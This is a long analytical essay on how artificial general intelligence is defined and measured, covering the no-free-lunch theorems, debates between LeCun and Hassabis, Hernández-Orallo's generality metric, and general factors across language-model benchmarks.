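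They reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense. This objection is mostly about the word "general", since Chollet says openly that intelligence is relative to a scope of tasks, and his formula would work just as well without the word. Their better argument is that a definition based on what a machine can do requires an ever-growing collection of benchmarks, while one based on learning has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. Even so, someone has to choose the new tasks, and must now also decide which ones are important.

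The proposal and ARC Prize's definition of AGI both emphasize learning, but they set different requirements. A machine that learned everything as fast as a person but never got better than people would meet ARC Prize's definition and fall short of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A machine that needed ten times as much practice as a person but ended up better at everything important would not meet ARC Prize's definition. It would arguably qualify as Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, because Goldfeder and colleagues set no minimum learning speed.

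### A slow learner that already knows almost everything

A machine might do every existing job as well as an expert, without supervision, but need a million examples to learn anything new. It would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter because it outperforms most people at most paid work, but it would fail ARC Prize's definition because a person can learn a new job from far fewer examples.

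It seems unreasonable to deny that a machine is an AGI if it knows almost everything but needs many examples to learn something new. A hospital that uses it as a radiologist has no reason to care how many scans it studied, and human radiologists also take decades to train. Its developers pay for the training once and can then copy the result, which is impossible with a human radiologist. Many new tasks are combinations of old ones, so the machine would rarely have to start from nothing. Learning from many examples can also be quick. If a thousand copies each practise on one example a second and pool what they learn, they get through a million examples in about 17 minutes.

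Training a machine on millions of examples of each task works when a computer can simulate the task, but not for a new disease with 200 known patients. There, a doctor who learns quickly is more useful than one who knows every other disease. The machine would also go out of date. If 5% of tasks changed each year and it learned none of the new versions, after ten years it could do only about 60% of them. The developers could retrain it, but then they would be doing part of the adapting, and Chollet would give them part of the credit. He compares a program that merely stores the result of someone's thinking to the ink and paper of a written proof.

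Chollet's side has trouble with the opposite case, a machine that can learn anything as efficiently as the best human student but knows nothing yet. By ARC Prize's definition it is already an AGI, since it could acquire any skill that people can, yet it cannot do a single job. Its efficiency indicates only what it could do with practice. A hospital choosing a radiologist for Monday needs to know what a machine can do now, while a government planning for diseases that nobody has seen yet needs to know how efficiently it can learn.

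Real models are harder to classify than either machine. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a clear example of the slow learner because it had solved a conjecture but had single-digit scores on simple games. That changed when OpenAI stopped the harness from discarding the model's reasoning. A low score on a test of learning can mean that the system learns slowly, or that it learned well enough and then lost what it had learned.

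## Whether generality is relative to the tasks chosen

Every definition of AGI considered so far depends on a choice of tasks. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments by the length of their programs, and Chollet measures efficiency over a stated scope of tasks. Some researchers conclude that "general" has no meaning until someone names a task distribution. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defends the strongest version of this thesis, that a claim that a system is AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it names no distribution.

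It is easy to accept the weaker claim that a verdict can change with the weights given to tasks. The pocket calculator overtook the early language model as soon as arithmetic counted for half of the test. But people use many relative words without naming a standard. Someone who calls a runner fast means fast for a person. The stronger thesis needs a reason to think that "general" has no such default, and its supporters usually start from a theorem.

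### The no-free-lunch theorem in miniature

Suppose a function gives "yes" or "no" at each of two points, A and B. A learner sees the value at A and has to guess the value at B. There are four possible functions and, excluding random guessing, four possible rules for guessing.

| Value at A | Value at B | Always guess yes | Always guess no | Copy A | Opposite of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong | right | wrong |
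| yes | no | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| no | yes | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| no | no | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Every rule for guessing B is right for two of the four functions. After the learner has seen A, two functions still fit, and they disagree about B, so any guess is right for only one of them. Tossing a coin is also right half the time on average. Guessing that B has the same value as A does no better over all four functions than guessing the opposite, even though the first looks like learning from experience and the second looks perverse.

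Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example that allows cleverer predictions. Someone eats oatmeal every morning and predicts beforehand whether it will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Three days have eight possible histories, and there are 128 complete rules for predicting them. Each rule gets all three days right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three of the other histories and two in the remaining three, so its average accuracy across all eight is again 50%. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result in the 1990s that, over all possible yes-or-no problems, weighted equally, every learner averages 50% on cases it has not seen.

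### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Writers on AGI often cite a related theorem about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of points, each with a hidden cost. A search algorithm picks a point, finds out its cost, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next one, like an engineer who tests one design after another to find the cheapest. They proved that for any two algorithms a and b, any number of steps m and any sequence of costs d,

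Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible assignment f of costs to points. In words, each sequence of costs turns up equally often whichever algorithm does the searching. Any measure of success that depends only on the costs found must therefore have the same average for both.

It follows that a method that always moves uphill is as good at finding the lowest point as one that always moves downhill. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average search time for any method that never tests the same point twice. If n of the N points are best, the method takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) tests on average to find one of them. Finding the one best design among 99 therefore takes an average of 50 tests, whichever of these methods an engineer uses.

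The theorem's equality holds for the sum over all functions, with every function weighted the same. Two algorithms may still perform differently on a particular problem, or on the problems people actually have. They may also differ in speed, because the theorem ignores running time and counts only tests of new points.

A later version covers smaller sets of functions. According to Igel and Toussaint, all search algorithms do equally well on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. Few sets meet this condition. With four points and two possible values, there are 16 functions and 65,535 non-empty sets of them, but only 31 of those sets are closed. Sets that matter in practice usually fail the condition because nearby points have similar values. For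 example, shuffling the heights of a landscape without cliffs would create cliffs, so the set of all such landscapes is not closed, and some search methods will do better on it than others.

### Real problems have structure

The main objection to using the theorem against general learners is that real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of possible ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a uniform distribution is not a neutral assumption. It makes the value at A useless as evidence about the value at B, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Suppose instead that the two functions with the same value at both points each turn up 40% of the time, and the other two 10% each. Predicting the same value at B as at A is then right 80% of the time, and predicting the opposite is right 20% of the time.

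Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data have structure of this sort and that different fields share much of it. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never compress. A random string has less than a one in 500,000 chance of being produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress a lot. The researchers trained neural networks on collections of images and tables, used the networks to compress the correct answers, and could rule out with extremely high confidence that those answers were random.

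They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were built for. They turned tables of data, on airline delays for example, into images and fed them to small networks designed for vision. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring columns of a table have no spatial relation to each other. The probability that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave to a number sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with randomly set parameters, were biased towards repetitive sequences.

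Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve many fields, which would explain why transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have replaced so many specialised designs. They add that a machine could choose the learner. If it tested 100 million candidates on 20,000 cases and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen learner's error on new cases was within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test cases.

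### What the reply leaves standing

This reply replaces the uniform distribution with one that favours simplicity. Performance still depends on the distribution, so the reply does not refute the theorem. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) objects that showing only that the real distribution is non-uniform does not establish which algorithm to use. In the small example, a distribution that gives 40% to each function whose values differ and 10% to each of the others is equally far from uniform, but under it guessing the opposite would be right 80% of the time. Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible distributions.

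So the reply needs Goldblum and colleagues' evidence about the structure of real data. That evidence is good, but it comes from data already collected, and using it to predict future data assumes that the future will resemble the past. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and no experiment will solve it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) rightly argues that researchers can prove a method works well relative to a *model*, meaning the set of hypotheses it is given to choose from, but that no model has an absolute justification. For example, fitting the best straight line is a sound method if the truth is close to a straight line, but the data alone cannot guarantee that it is.

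Low complexity is also not enough to make something learnable in practice. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a learner who doesn't recognise them will find no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't run many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

The theorem still shows that no learner is universal, but it does not support Goldfeder and colleagues' further claim that specialists should beat generalists because a system gains by fitting its target problem. Suppose one function in a million has structure, and a learner averages 90% accuracy on the structured functions. It must lose as much elsewhere as it gains there, but the loss is spread over the other 999,999, where its accuracy drops from 50% to 49.99996%. A learner can therefore be competent across every field of human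 interest and lose accuracy only on noise that nobody wants to predict. Specialists may still win because memory and computation are finite, or because training on one task interferes with another, but those are empirical claims about particular systems.

### Checking *The Relativity of AGI*

Majumdar tries to turn the thesis into a set of theorems. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure, and a budget of resources such as computation and time. An agent qualifies if it meets nine conditions. It must be broad, adapt quickly, transfer what it learns, combine skills, and cope with altered tasks. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, match its confidence to its accuracy, and obey constraints. To be broad, for example, it must reach a set standard on a large enough share of the tasks, weighted by the distribution.

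According to one theorem, whether an agent is AGI can change with the task distribution. The proof takes a task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on each in turn. This follows almost immediately from the definition, which refers to a distribution, because few agents are equally good at everything. But everyone would call a distribution with a single task narrow, and under this definition a calculator tested only on addition would meet the breadth condition. To support the stronger thesis, the proof would have to show that verdicts differ among distributions that people would accept as broad, and it does not.

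A claim of generality can also be well defined without a distribution. One could require an agent to do adequately under *every* distribution over some set of tasks. Majumdar shows that, for a finite set, the agent's lowest average score over all distributions equals its score on its worst task. The agent must therefore do adequately on each task, which is a demanding but clear requirement. Hassabis's insistence that an AGI have *all* the cognitive abilities of people is a standard of this type, and applying it requires a list of abilities but no weights.

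Some comparisons also need no weights. If one system is at least as good as another at every task in a set, and better at some, no choice of weights can rank it lower. A learner can have such a lead over the tasks that people care about, but not over all possible functions, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that all learners have the same average performance across those functions.

An arbitrarily small change to the task distribution can destroy an agent's status as AGI only if the agent is exactly at the threshold for breadth. Suppose the breadth condition requires success on 90% of tasks and an agent succeeds on 99%. Pushing its failures above 10% would mean replacing about 9% of the distribution with tasks that it fails. Majumdar's abstract omits this restriction when it describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, although the theorem includes it by requiring the change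 to exceed the failure rate that the condition tolerates.

Three further results fare worse:

- **Robustness.** The theorem says that an agent cannot be robust if some permitted alteration, such as rewording, makes it do noticeably worse on any share of tasks. But the robustness condition tolerates a stated share of failures. If rewording hurts the agent on 1% of tasks and the condition allows 5%, the agent passes. The proof works only when the tolerance is zero.
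- **Transfer.** Majumdar applies a standard bound on the expected gap between performance on practised tasks and on new ones from the same distribution. The gap is at most √(2I/n), where n is the number of practised tasks and I is how much information the agent has absorbed about them. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. This limits how far practice results can mislead, not how much an agent can transfer. He concludes that results are unreliable when I is small, but the formula implies the reverse.
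- **Certification.** Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property. Majumdar infers that no procedure can reliably decide which agents are AGI. But Rice's theorem relies on programs that may run forever, and his agents have limited budgets. In principle, a tester can run an agent on each task until it finishes or exhausts its budget. Even if the tasks are infinite in number, finitely many carry 99.9% of the weight, which settles every case that is not close to the borderline.

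The last of these matters because Majumdar uses it to argue that AI systems cannot improve themselves by checking that each new version is still general. Even a valid theorem would rule out only a method that gives the right answer for every possible agent. A self-improving system needs to check only one successor at a time, and it can rely on strong evidence.

Under these definitions, anyone who claims that a system is general should specify a set of tasks, a standard of performance and a budget, plus weights if the claim rests on an average.

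### The argument that humans are specialised

Most definitions of AGI take human beings as the one known example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects this example. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later, he and three co-authors made the case in writing.

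Goldfeder and colleagues consider two ideas of human generality. One is that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things, from planning a trip to walking across a room. The other is that humanity can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. In their view, anyone who holds either idea defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

Their argument starts from evolution, which shaped people for survival in the physical world. They cite *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving about, are hard for computers, while much of what people find hard is easy for computers. Walking is complex but feels simple because our ancestors' lives depended on it. This is a fair account of why some tasks feel easy, but it explains much less about how far human learning can reach, because a capacity that evolved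 for survival may serve many other purposes, such as doing calculus.

Chess is their main example of a limit. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues say that he is good only by human standards. LeCun blames the brain's small capacity for searching through sequences of moves. All of this is true, but it concerns performance, and generality is a matter of breadth. A system that plays a thousand games moderately well is broader than one that plays a single game perfectly. Chess counts against human generality only if "general" means able to reach the highest possible level at everything, and few definitions of AGI ask for that. (Animals that navigate by echo are a better example, since most people can hardly do this at all.)

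Finally, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. Arithmetic supports this. Ten yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1,024 functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each combination, a number with 309 digits. With 100 inputs, writing down a typical function would require about 10^30 answers, far more than all the world's computers could store.

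But the same count rules out every physical machine, and nearly all the functions it counts are noise, so a person who cannot learn one of them has not missed a pattern. The fraction would be informative if it covered structured problems, or problems that anyone might want to solve, but nobody knows how to calculate it for those.

### General or universal

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures as success across all computable environments. Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. According to The Decoder, Hassabis conceded that, in practice, the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. He used "generality" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given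 enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

A patient person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, but so can a cheap computer with unlimited memory. If this ability were enough for generality, the computer would be as general as a human being. Carrying out a program that somebody supplies also differs from learning one from data.

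Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is false for learning. For any computable predictor that guesses the next item in a series of yeses and noes, a second program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess. The resulting series is computable, yet the predictor is wrong every time, however much data it gets. In the oatmeal example, this series is the one history in which a given rule is wrong on all three days. If brains are Turing machines, even approximately, then each brain would wrongly predict every item in some computable series. The claim is easier to defend if it is about which programs an architecture could run, rather than what it could discover for itself.

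Goldfeder and colleagues raise a different objection. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but argue that even if it were, people would not be general, because with finite memory, time and attention they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The point about time is strong. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person could work through one position a minute by hand. Reproducing one second of the program's work would take the person almost two years without sleep. It would be odd to say that people have an ability if they would need to live a million years to use it.

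The rejoinder defeats the argument from Turing machines, but it doesn't establish that humans are narrow, because a mind with limited time and memory may still be able to do many kinds of task. Hassabis's better argument is that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. They also built the program that beats Carlsen, and they routinely get around their limits with writing, machines and cooperation. If such aids count, humans can do much more than an unaided brain could, but those abilities then belong partly to the aids and to other people.

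### Gopnik's objection

The psychologist Alison Gopnik shares LeCun's conclusion. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, and she regards AGI as little more than a marketing slogan. While LeCun's argument counts possible functions, Gopnik argues that different problems need different cognitive abilities and that these can conflict, as fast learning and long-term planning do in young children. If she is right, intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of.

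A conflict within one mind need not limit a group of minds, though. Goldblum and colleagues took a small image-recognition network that did well with small training sets and a large one that did well with big training sets. They averaged the networks' outputs, favouring the small one wherever it fitted the data, and the combination did well with training sets of both sizes. Developers can also let one copy of a model learn quickly while another stays fixed. Gopnik thinks that similar limits apply to machines, and they may, but a machine can escape some of them by using more hardware, which a child cannot do.

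Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist who doubts the g factor, notes in the same article that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which people a few hundred years ago could not have imagined. He takes this as evidence that cultures change what people learn rather than how intelligent they are. It also helps the other side, because it is some of the best evidence that human learning extends far beyond the tasks for which it evolved.

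### Which parts of the quarrel are about facts

A good way to test whether LeCun and Hassabis disagree about more than the word "general" is to restate their positions without it. Neither thinks that a person could learn every computable function in a lifetime. Both accept that finite systems have to specialise somewhat, that computers play better chess than Carlsen, and that people have mastered many things their ancestors never needed. Given these facts, LeCun calls humans specialised but adaptable, and Hassabis calls them extremely general. This part of their disagreement is verbal, because LeCun measures people against all possible tasks, while Hassabis is impressed by how far people have gone beyond what their brains evolved to do.

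Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are only arguing about semantics, and reply that semantics matter when a word defines a whole field's goal. They worry that researchers who believe humans are general may aim only to copy humans and neglect useful tasks that people cannot do. This concern about the word's effects is reasonable, but it gives no further reason to think that humans are narrow.

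A factual disagreement remains about whether one system can match specialists in many fields. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will predict structures less well than a system built only for that, and they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised program for the task. The evidence against their view includes the spread of transformers into many fields and GPT-6 Astra, a single model with excellent results in both hard mathematics and unfamiliar games. A fair experiment would give a generalist and a specialist equal computation and compare them on the specialist's task. The result might not settle the disagreement, because Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system could keep up by developing specialised internal parts. Unless they say beforehand what would count as such a part, they could describe any successful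 generalist as a set of specialists.

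## Generality as a measurable trait of a system

José Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the anytime intelligence test, treats generality as something one can measure in a single person, animal or program. He and his colleagues consider a system general if it can do all the tasks of some kind up to a certain difficulty, even if it fails at harder ones.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate this with two calculators. An ordinary pocket calculator can't multiply numbers that are too long for it, but people still consider it general for multiplication. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general, because its failures would have nothing to do with difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo don't think the no-free-lunch theorem rules out this kind of generality, because a system can handle all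 the easy problems without excelling at every possible problem.

### Success plotted against difficulty

An *agent characteristic curve* plots a system's success rate against task difficulty. Suppose a test has two tasks at each of five difficulty levels. Agent A solves both tasks at levels 1, 2 and 3 and none above. Agent B solves both tasks at level 3 but only one at each of the other levels. Both agents solve six of the ten tasks, so their averages are equal, but A's curve stays at 100% through level 3 and then drops to zero, while B's is 100% at level 3 and 50% at every other level. B fails one of the easiest tasks and solves one of the hardest, which suggests that it specialises in a kind of task found at every level.

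Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo turn this difference into a number. At each level they calculate the variance of the agent's results, a standard measure of how much the results differ from one another. Then they add up the variances and take the inverse:

generality = 1 / (sum of the variances at all levels).

A's two results are the same at every level, so all its variances are zero and its generality is infinite. B has one success and one failure at four of the levels. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance at each of these levels is 0.25. These four variances add up to 1, so B's generality is 1.

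An agent that solves everything up to level 2 and nothing above it also has infinite generality, and so does one that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing above it. An agent's *capability* is a separate quantity that measures how far up the scale it gets. Two perfectly general agents are easy to compare, because the more capable one can solve everything that the other can.

However, the formula has a flaw. Suppose agent C fails everything at levels 1 and 2 and solves everything at levels 3, 4 and 5. Its variances are all zero, so it has infinite generality even though it can't do the easiest tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use a formula that avoids this problem. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, then

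capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh,

generality = 1 / √(2M − Ψ²).

Capability is the area under the curve. M is the same area with each part multiplied by its difficulty, so it is larger when the successes are on hard tasks. Of two agents with equal capability, the one that succeeds on easier tasks is therefore more general. If each level is one unit wide, agents A, B and C all have a capability of 3, but M is 4.5 for A, 7.5 for B and 10.5 for C. A's generality is still infinite, B's is 0.41, and C's is 0.29, the lowest possible for its capability on this test. (A stone, which solves nothing, also comes out as infinitely general, so the number means little without the capability next to it.)

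The measure is useful because it shows how predictable a system is. Anyone who knows a general agent's capability and a task's difficulty can predict fairly reliably whether the agent will succeed, but they can't do this for an agent like B.

### Results for people, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a wide range of tests. In one, 48 people and 12 programs had to complete letter series from the C-test. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions. They had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series with that pattern but failed simple series with other patterns.

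In another test, 496 people tried to solve 23 mazes, and about 13% of them failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Ten rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 71 they had already smelled. Most of the rats had low generality, because their success depended only slightly on the number of odours they had to remember. This casts doubt on the usual assumption that a rat has a fixed memory capacity and fails beyond it.

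On one simple benchmark, programs that used Q-learning had about the same capability as people but higher generality. This result applies only to the tasks in that benchmark, so it does not show that Q-learning is closer than people to general intelligence.

### Whether the difficulty scale brings the task distribution back

Hernández-Orallo showed in 2014 that an average score over many tasks depends on how much each level of difficulty counts and which tasks represent each level. The curve makes the weighting much less important because it shows every level separately, but the choice of tasks still matters. If a tester picked only the kind of task that B can do, B would solve everything at all five levels and be rated infinitely general. Likewise, the pocket calculator would be rated perfectly general on a test made up entirely of sums, with more digits at each level.

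The tester must also decide how difficult each task is. If a new scale puts B's six successes at levels 1 to 3 and its four failures at levels 4 and 5, B is now perfectly general and A is not. For any agent, a tester can choose a scale that gives this result, much as a contrived reference machine can give almost any policy a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

A difficulty scale is harder to rig than a reference machine if it has a basis outside the agent. For example, remembering 50 odours takes more memory than remembering five, regardless of the agent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call such a scale *intrinsic*. The alternative is to call a task hard if most test-takers fail it, but then an agent's generality depends on who else took the test. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had to accept this dependence for video games because they found no good intrinsic scale.

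Even reasonable intrinsic scales of difficulty can rank programs differently by generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They rated each flower's difficulty first by how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to a different species, and then by how many steps a decision tree needs to classify it. The most general program differed between the two scales. More capable programs tended to be less general on the first scale (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general on the second (0.11).

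Putting different fields on one scale is even harder, because it requires deciding how many odours are as difficult to remember as a given theorem is to prove. The resources each task requires could be compared, but they depend on who is doing it. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is very laborious for a person and trivial for a computer. On a scale based on human effort, a machine would therefore succeed at "hard" tasks and fail at "easy" ones.

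The measure is therefore only a partial answer to the argument that generality is relative, because it still measures generality over a chosen set of tasks. Once someone has fixed that set and a well-founded difficulty scale, an agent's generality is a fact about the agent, and nobody has to decide how important each task is.

### A different measure under the same name

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do many kinds of task, that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that success comes from a real underlying capacity. They keep only the first. As evidence, they report that the models that score best on ARC-AGI don't always do best on LMArena, a benchmark based on people's preferences. This is a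 good reason not to treat an ARC-AGI score as a measure of usefulness, but it doesn't rule out an underlying capacity, which could be one of several things that affect people's preferences.

The paper gives two definitions of generality. The first is a system's average performance over a task distribution, which makes generality relative to the distribution. The paper then argues that an average is not enough, because it doesn't distinguish a model that fails only trivial tasks from one that fails only the hardest ones. This argument is correct, but it also defeats the first definition, which is itself an average.

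Their second definition is the inverse of a spread, and they credit the idea to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. But the formula is different:

spread² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the agent solves. This measures how far its successes lie from their own average, so an agent loses generality by solving tasks at many different levels. The table compares the three formulas, again with each level one unit wide.

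| Tasks solved | Capability | Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo | Hernández-Orallo and colleagues | Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all at levels 1–3 | 3 | infinite | infinite | 0.67 |
| B: all at level 3, half elsewhere | 3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| C: all at levels 3–5 | 3 | infinite | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| All at levels 1–2 | 2 | infinite | infinite | 1.22 |
| All at levels 1–5 | 5 | infinite | infinite | 0.31 |

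In the last column, the agent that solves every task has the lowest generality score of the five, and the one that stops after level 2 scores about four times as high. Under this formula, solving an extra task can never raise an agent's score. The formula therefore doesn't measure generality, although Dhar and colleagues' argument for looking at the shape of the curve is still sound.

### The g factor in people

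Psychologists derive the *g factor* from differences between people. Charles Spearman proposed it in 1904 to explain the correlations between scores on different mental tests. One way to calculate it is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. It also predicts educational attainment and job performance well, and g scores from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

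The correlations between tests can arise without a single underlying mental capacity. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If there are 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50, two tests will share about 25, which is enough for a correlation of about 0.5 without any general ability.

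Whatever its cause, g describes variation across a population. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no variation to explain and so no g factor, however versatile each person was. A person's g score indicates how well they perform overall compared with others, not how even their performance is across tasks. A population with a strong g factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

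In the maze experiment, by contrast, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation among the 496 people, so there was no dominant g factor, yet some individuals were very general by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure. The two approaches also need different tests. Psychologists leave out questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, because these don't distinguish between people. An agent characteristic curve needs tasks at both of these extremes to show where an agent's success begins and ends.

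### One strong factor among AI models

Researchers have looked for a similar factor by treating AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation among 591 models on 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models on 5. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis of 29 models that found several related factors, including comprehension and reasoning.

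Most of these figures are higher than those for people. They show that the models rank in much the same order on every benchmark, not that any model is broad. Ten chess programs of increasing quality, tested on five variants of chess, would probably produce a very strong factor too. Part of the factor among AI models comes from progress over time, since later models are generally better than early ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes this trend, which lowers the figure from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac call what they found general *achievement*, because it resembles accumulated knowledge more than an ability to reason about new problems.

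*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports that the factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The paper presents this as evidence of growing specialisation. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and the paper calls its results provisional.

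As further evidence of specialisation, the paper reports that most correlations between benchmarks are negative after the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly a result of the method. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark has to be below it on others, and with five benchmarks this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlation that remains between the two hardest benchmarks, in mathematics and science, is more informative.

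Even if the factor did weaken, models would not necessarily have become narrower. Suppose one company greatly improves its model's mathematics and another greatly improves its model's translation, and neither model gets worse at anything. The models' rankings on mathematics and translation benchmarks now differ, so the factor weakens, although both models can do more than before.

### Whether mastering language makes a model general

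In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judge generality by what a single model can attempt rather than by correlations. They argued in 2023 that language models were general in five ways: in their topics, tasks, languages, kinds of input (such as text and images), and ability to follow new instructions. The last is the most important to their argument, because a narrow system does only the tasks its engineers trained it to do, even if there are several. A language model can also attempt a new task from a description, such as finding "equiantonyms", which are pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They compare the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

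Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language has this effect because predicting the next word requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. They can also call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

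Joscha Bach objects that today's models need far too much text and computing power. This objection is reasonable if intelligence means learning efficiently, as it does for Chollet, but it doesn't show that the models lack breadth. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint holds the model to a high standard, since a machine that could do everything an accomplished researcher can do would meet many definitions of AGI. The second matters more, because a definition that requires every human cognitive ability would include creativity. But GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics by July 2026, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without at least some creativity.

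A better objection, based on the agent characteristic curve, is that mastering language greatly widens the range of tasks a model can attempt, but Hernández-Orallo's measure also requires consistent success on the easy ones. A model that fails at easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones has a curve like agent B's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes models that could reason at PhD level but failed at easier tasks.

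### The model, the harness or the team

To measure a system's generality, the tester has to decide what belongs to the system, because the same model may be general in one software harness and specialised in another. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, each measure the model together with a particular harness. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers usually design harnesses for a particular field and build in knowledge of it, which can make the system worse at other tasks.

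Some researchers expect general intelligence to come from a group. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the traditional picture of a single enormous mind almost certainly wrong. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. This is hard to reconcile with Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with the first large language models, unless "AGI" now means more than breadth.

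Tomašev and colleagues call such a group a *patchwork AGI* if the group is general but no single member is. In their example, one agent coordinates the writing of a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

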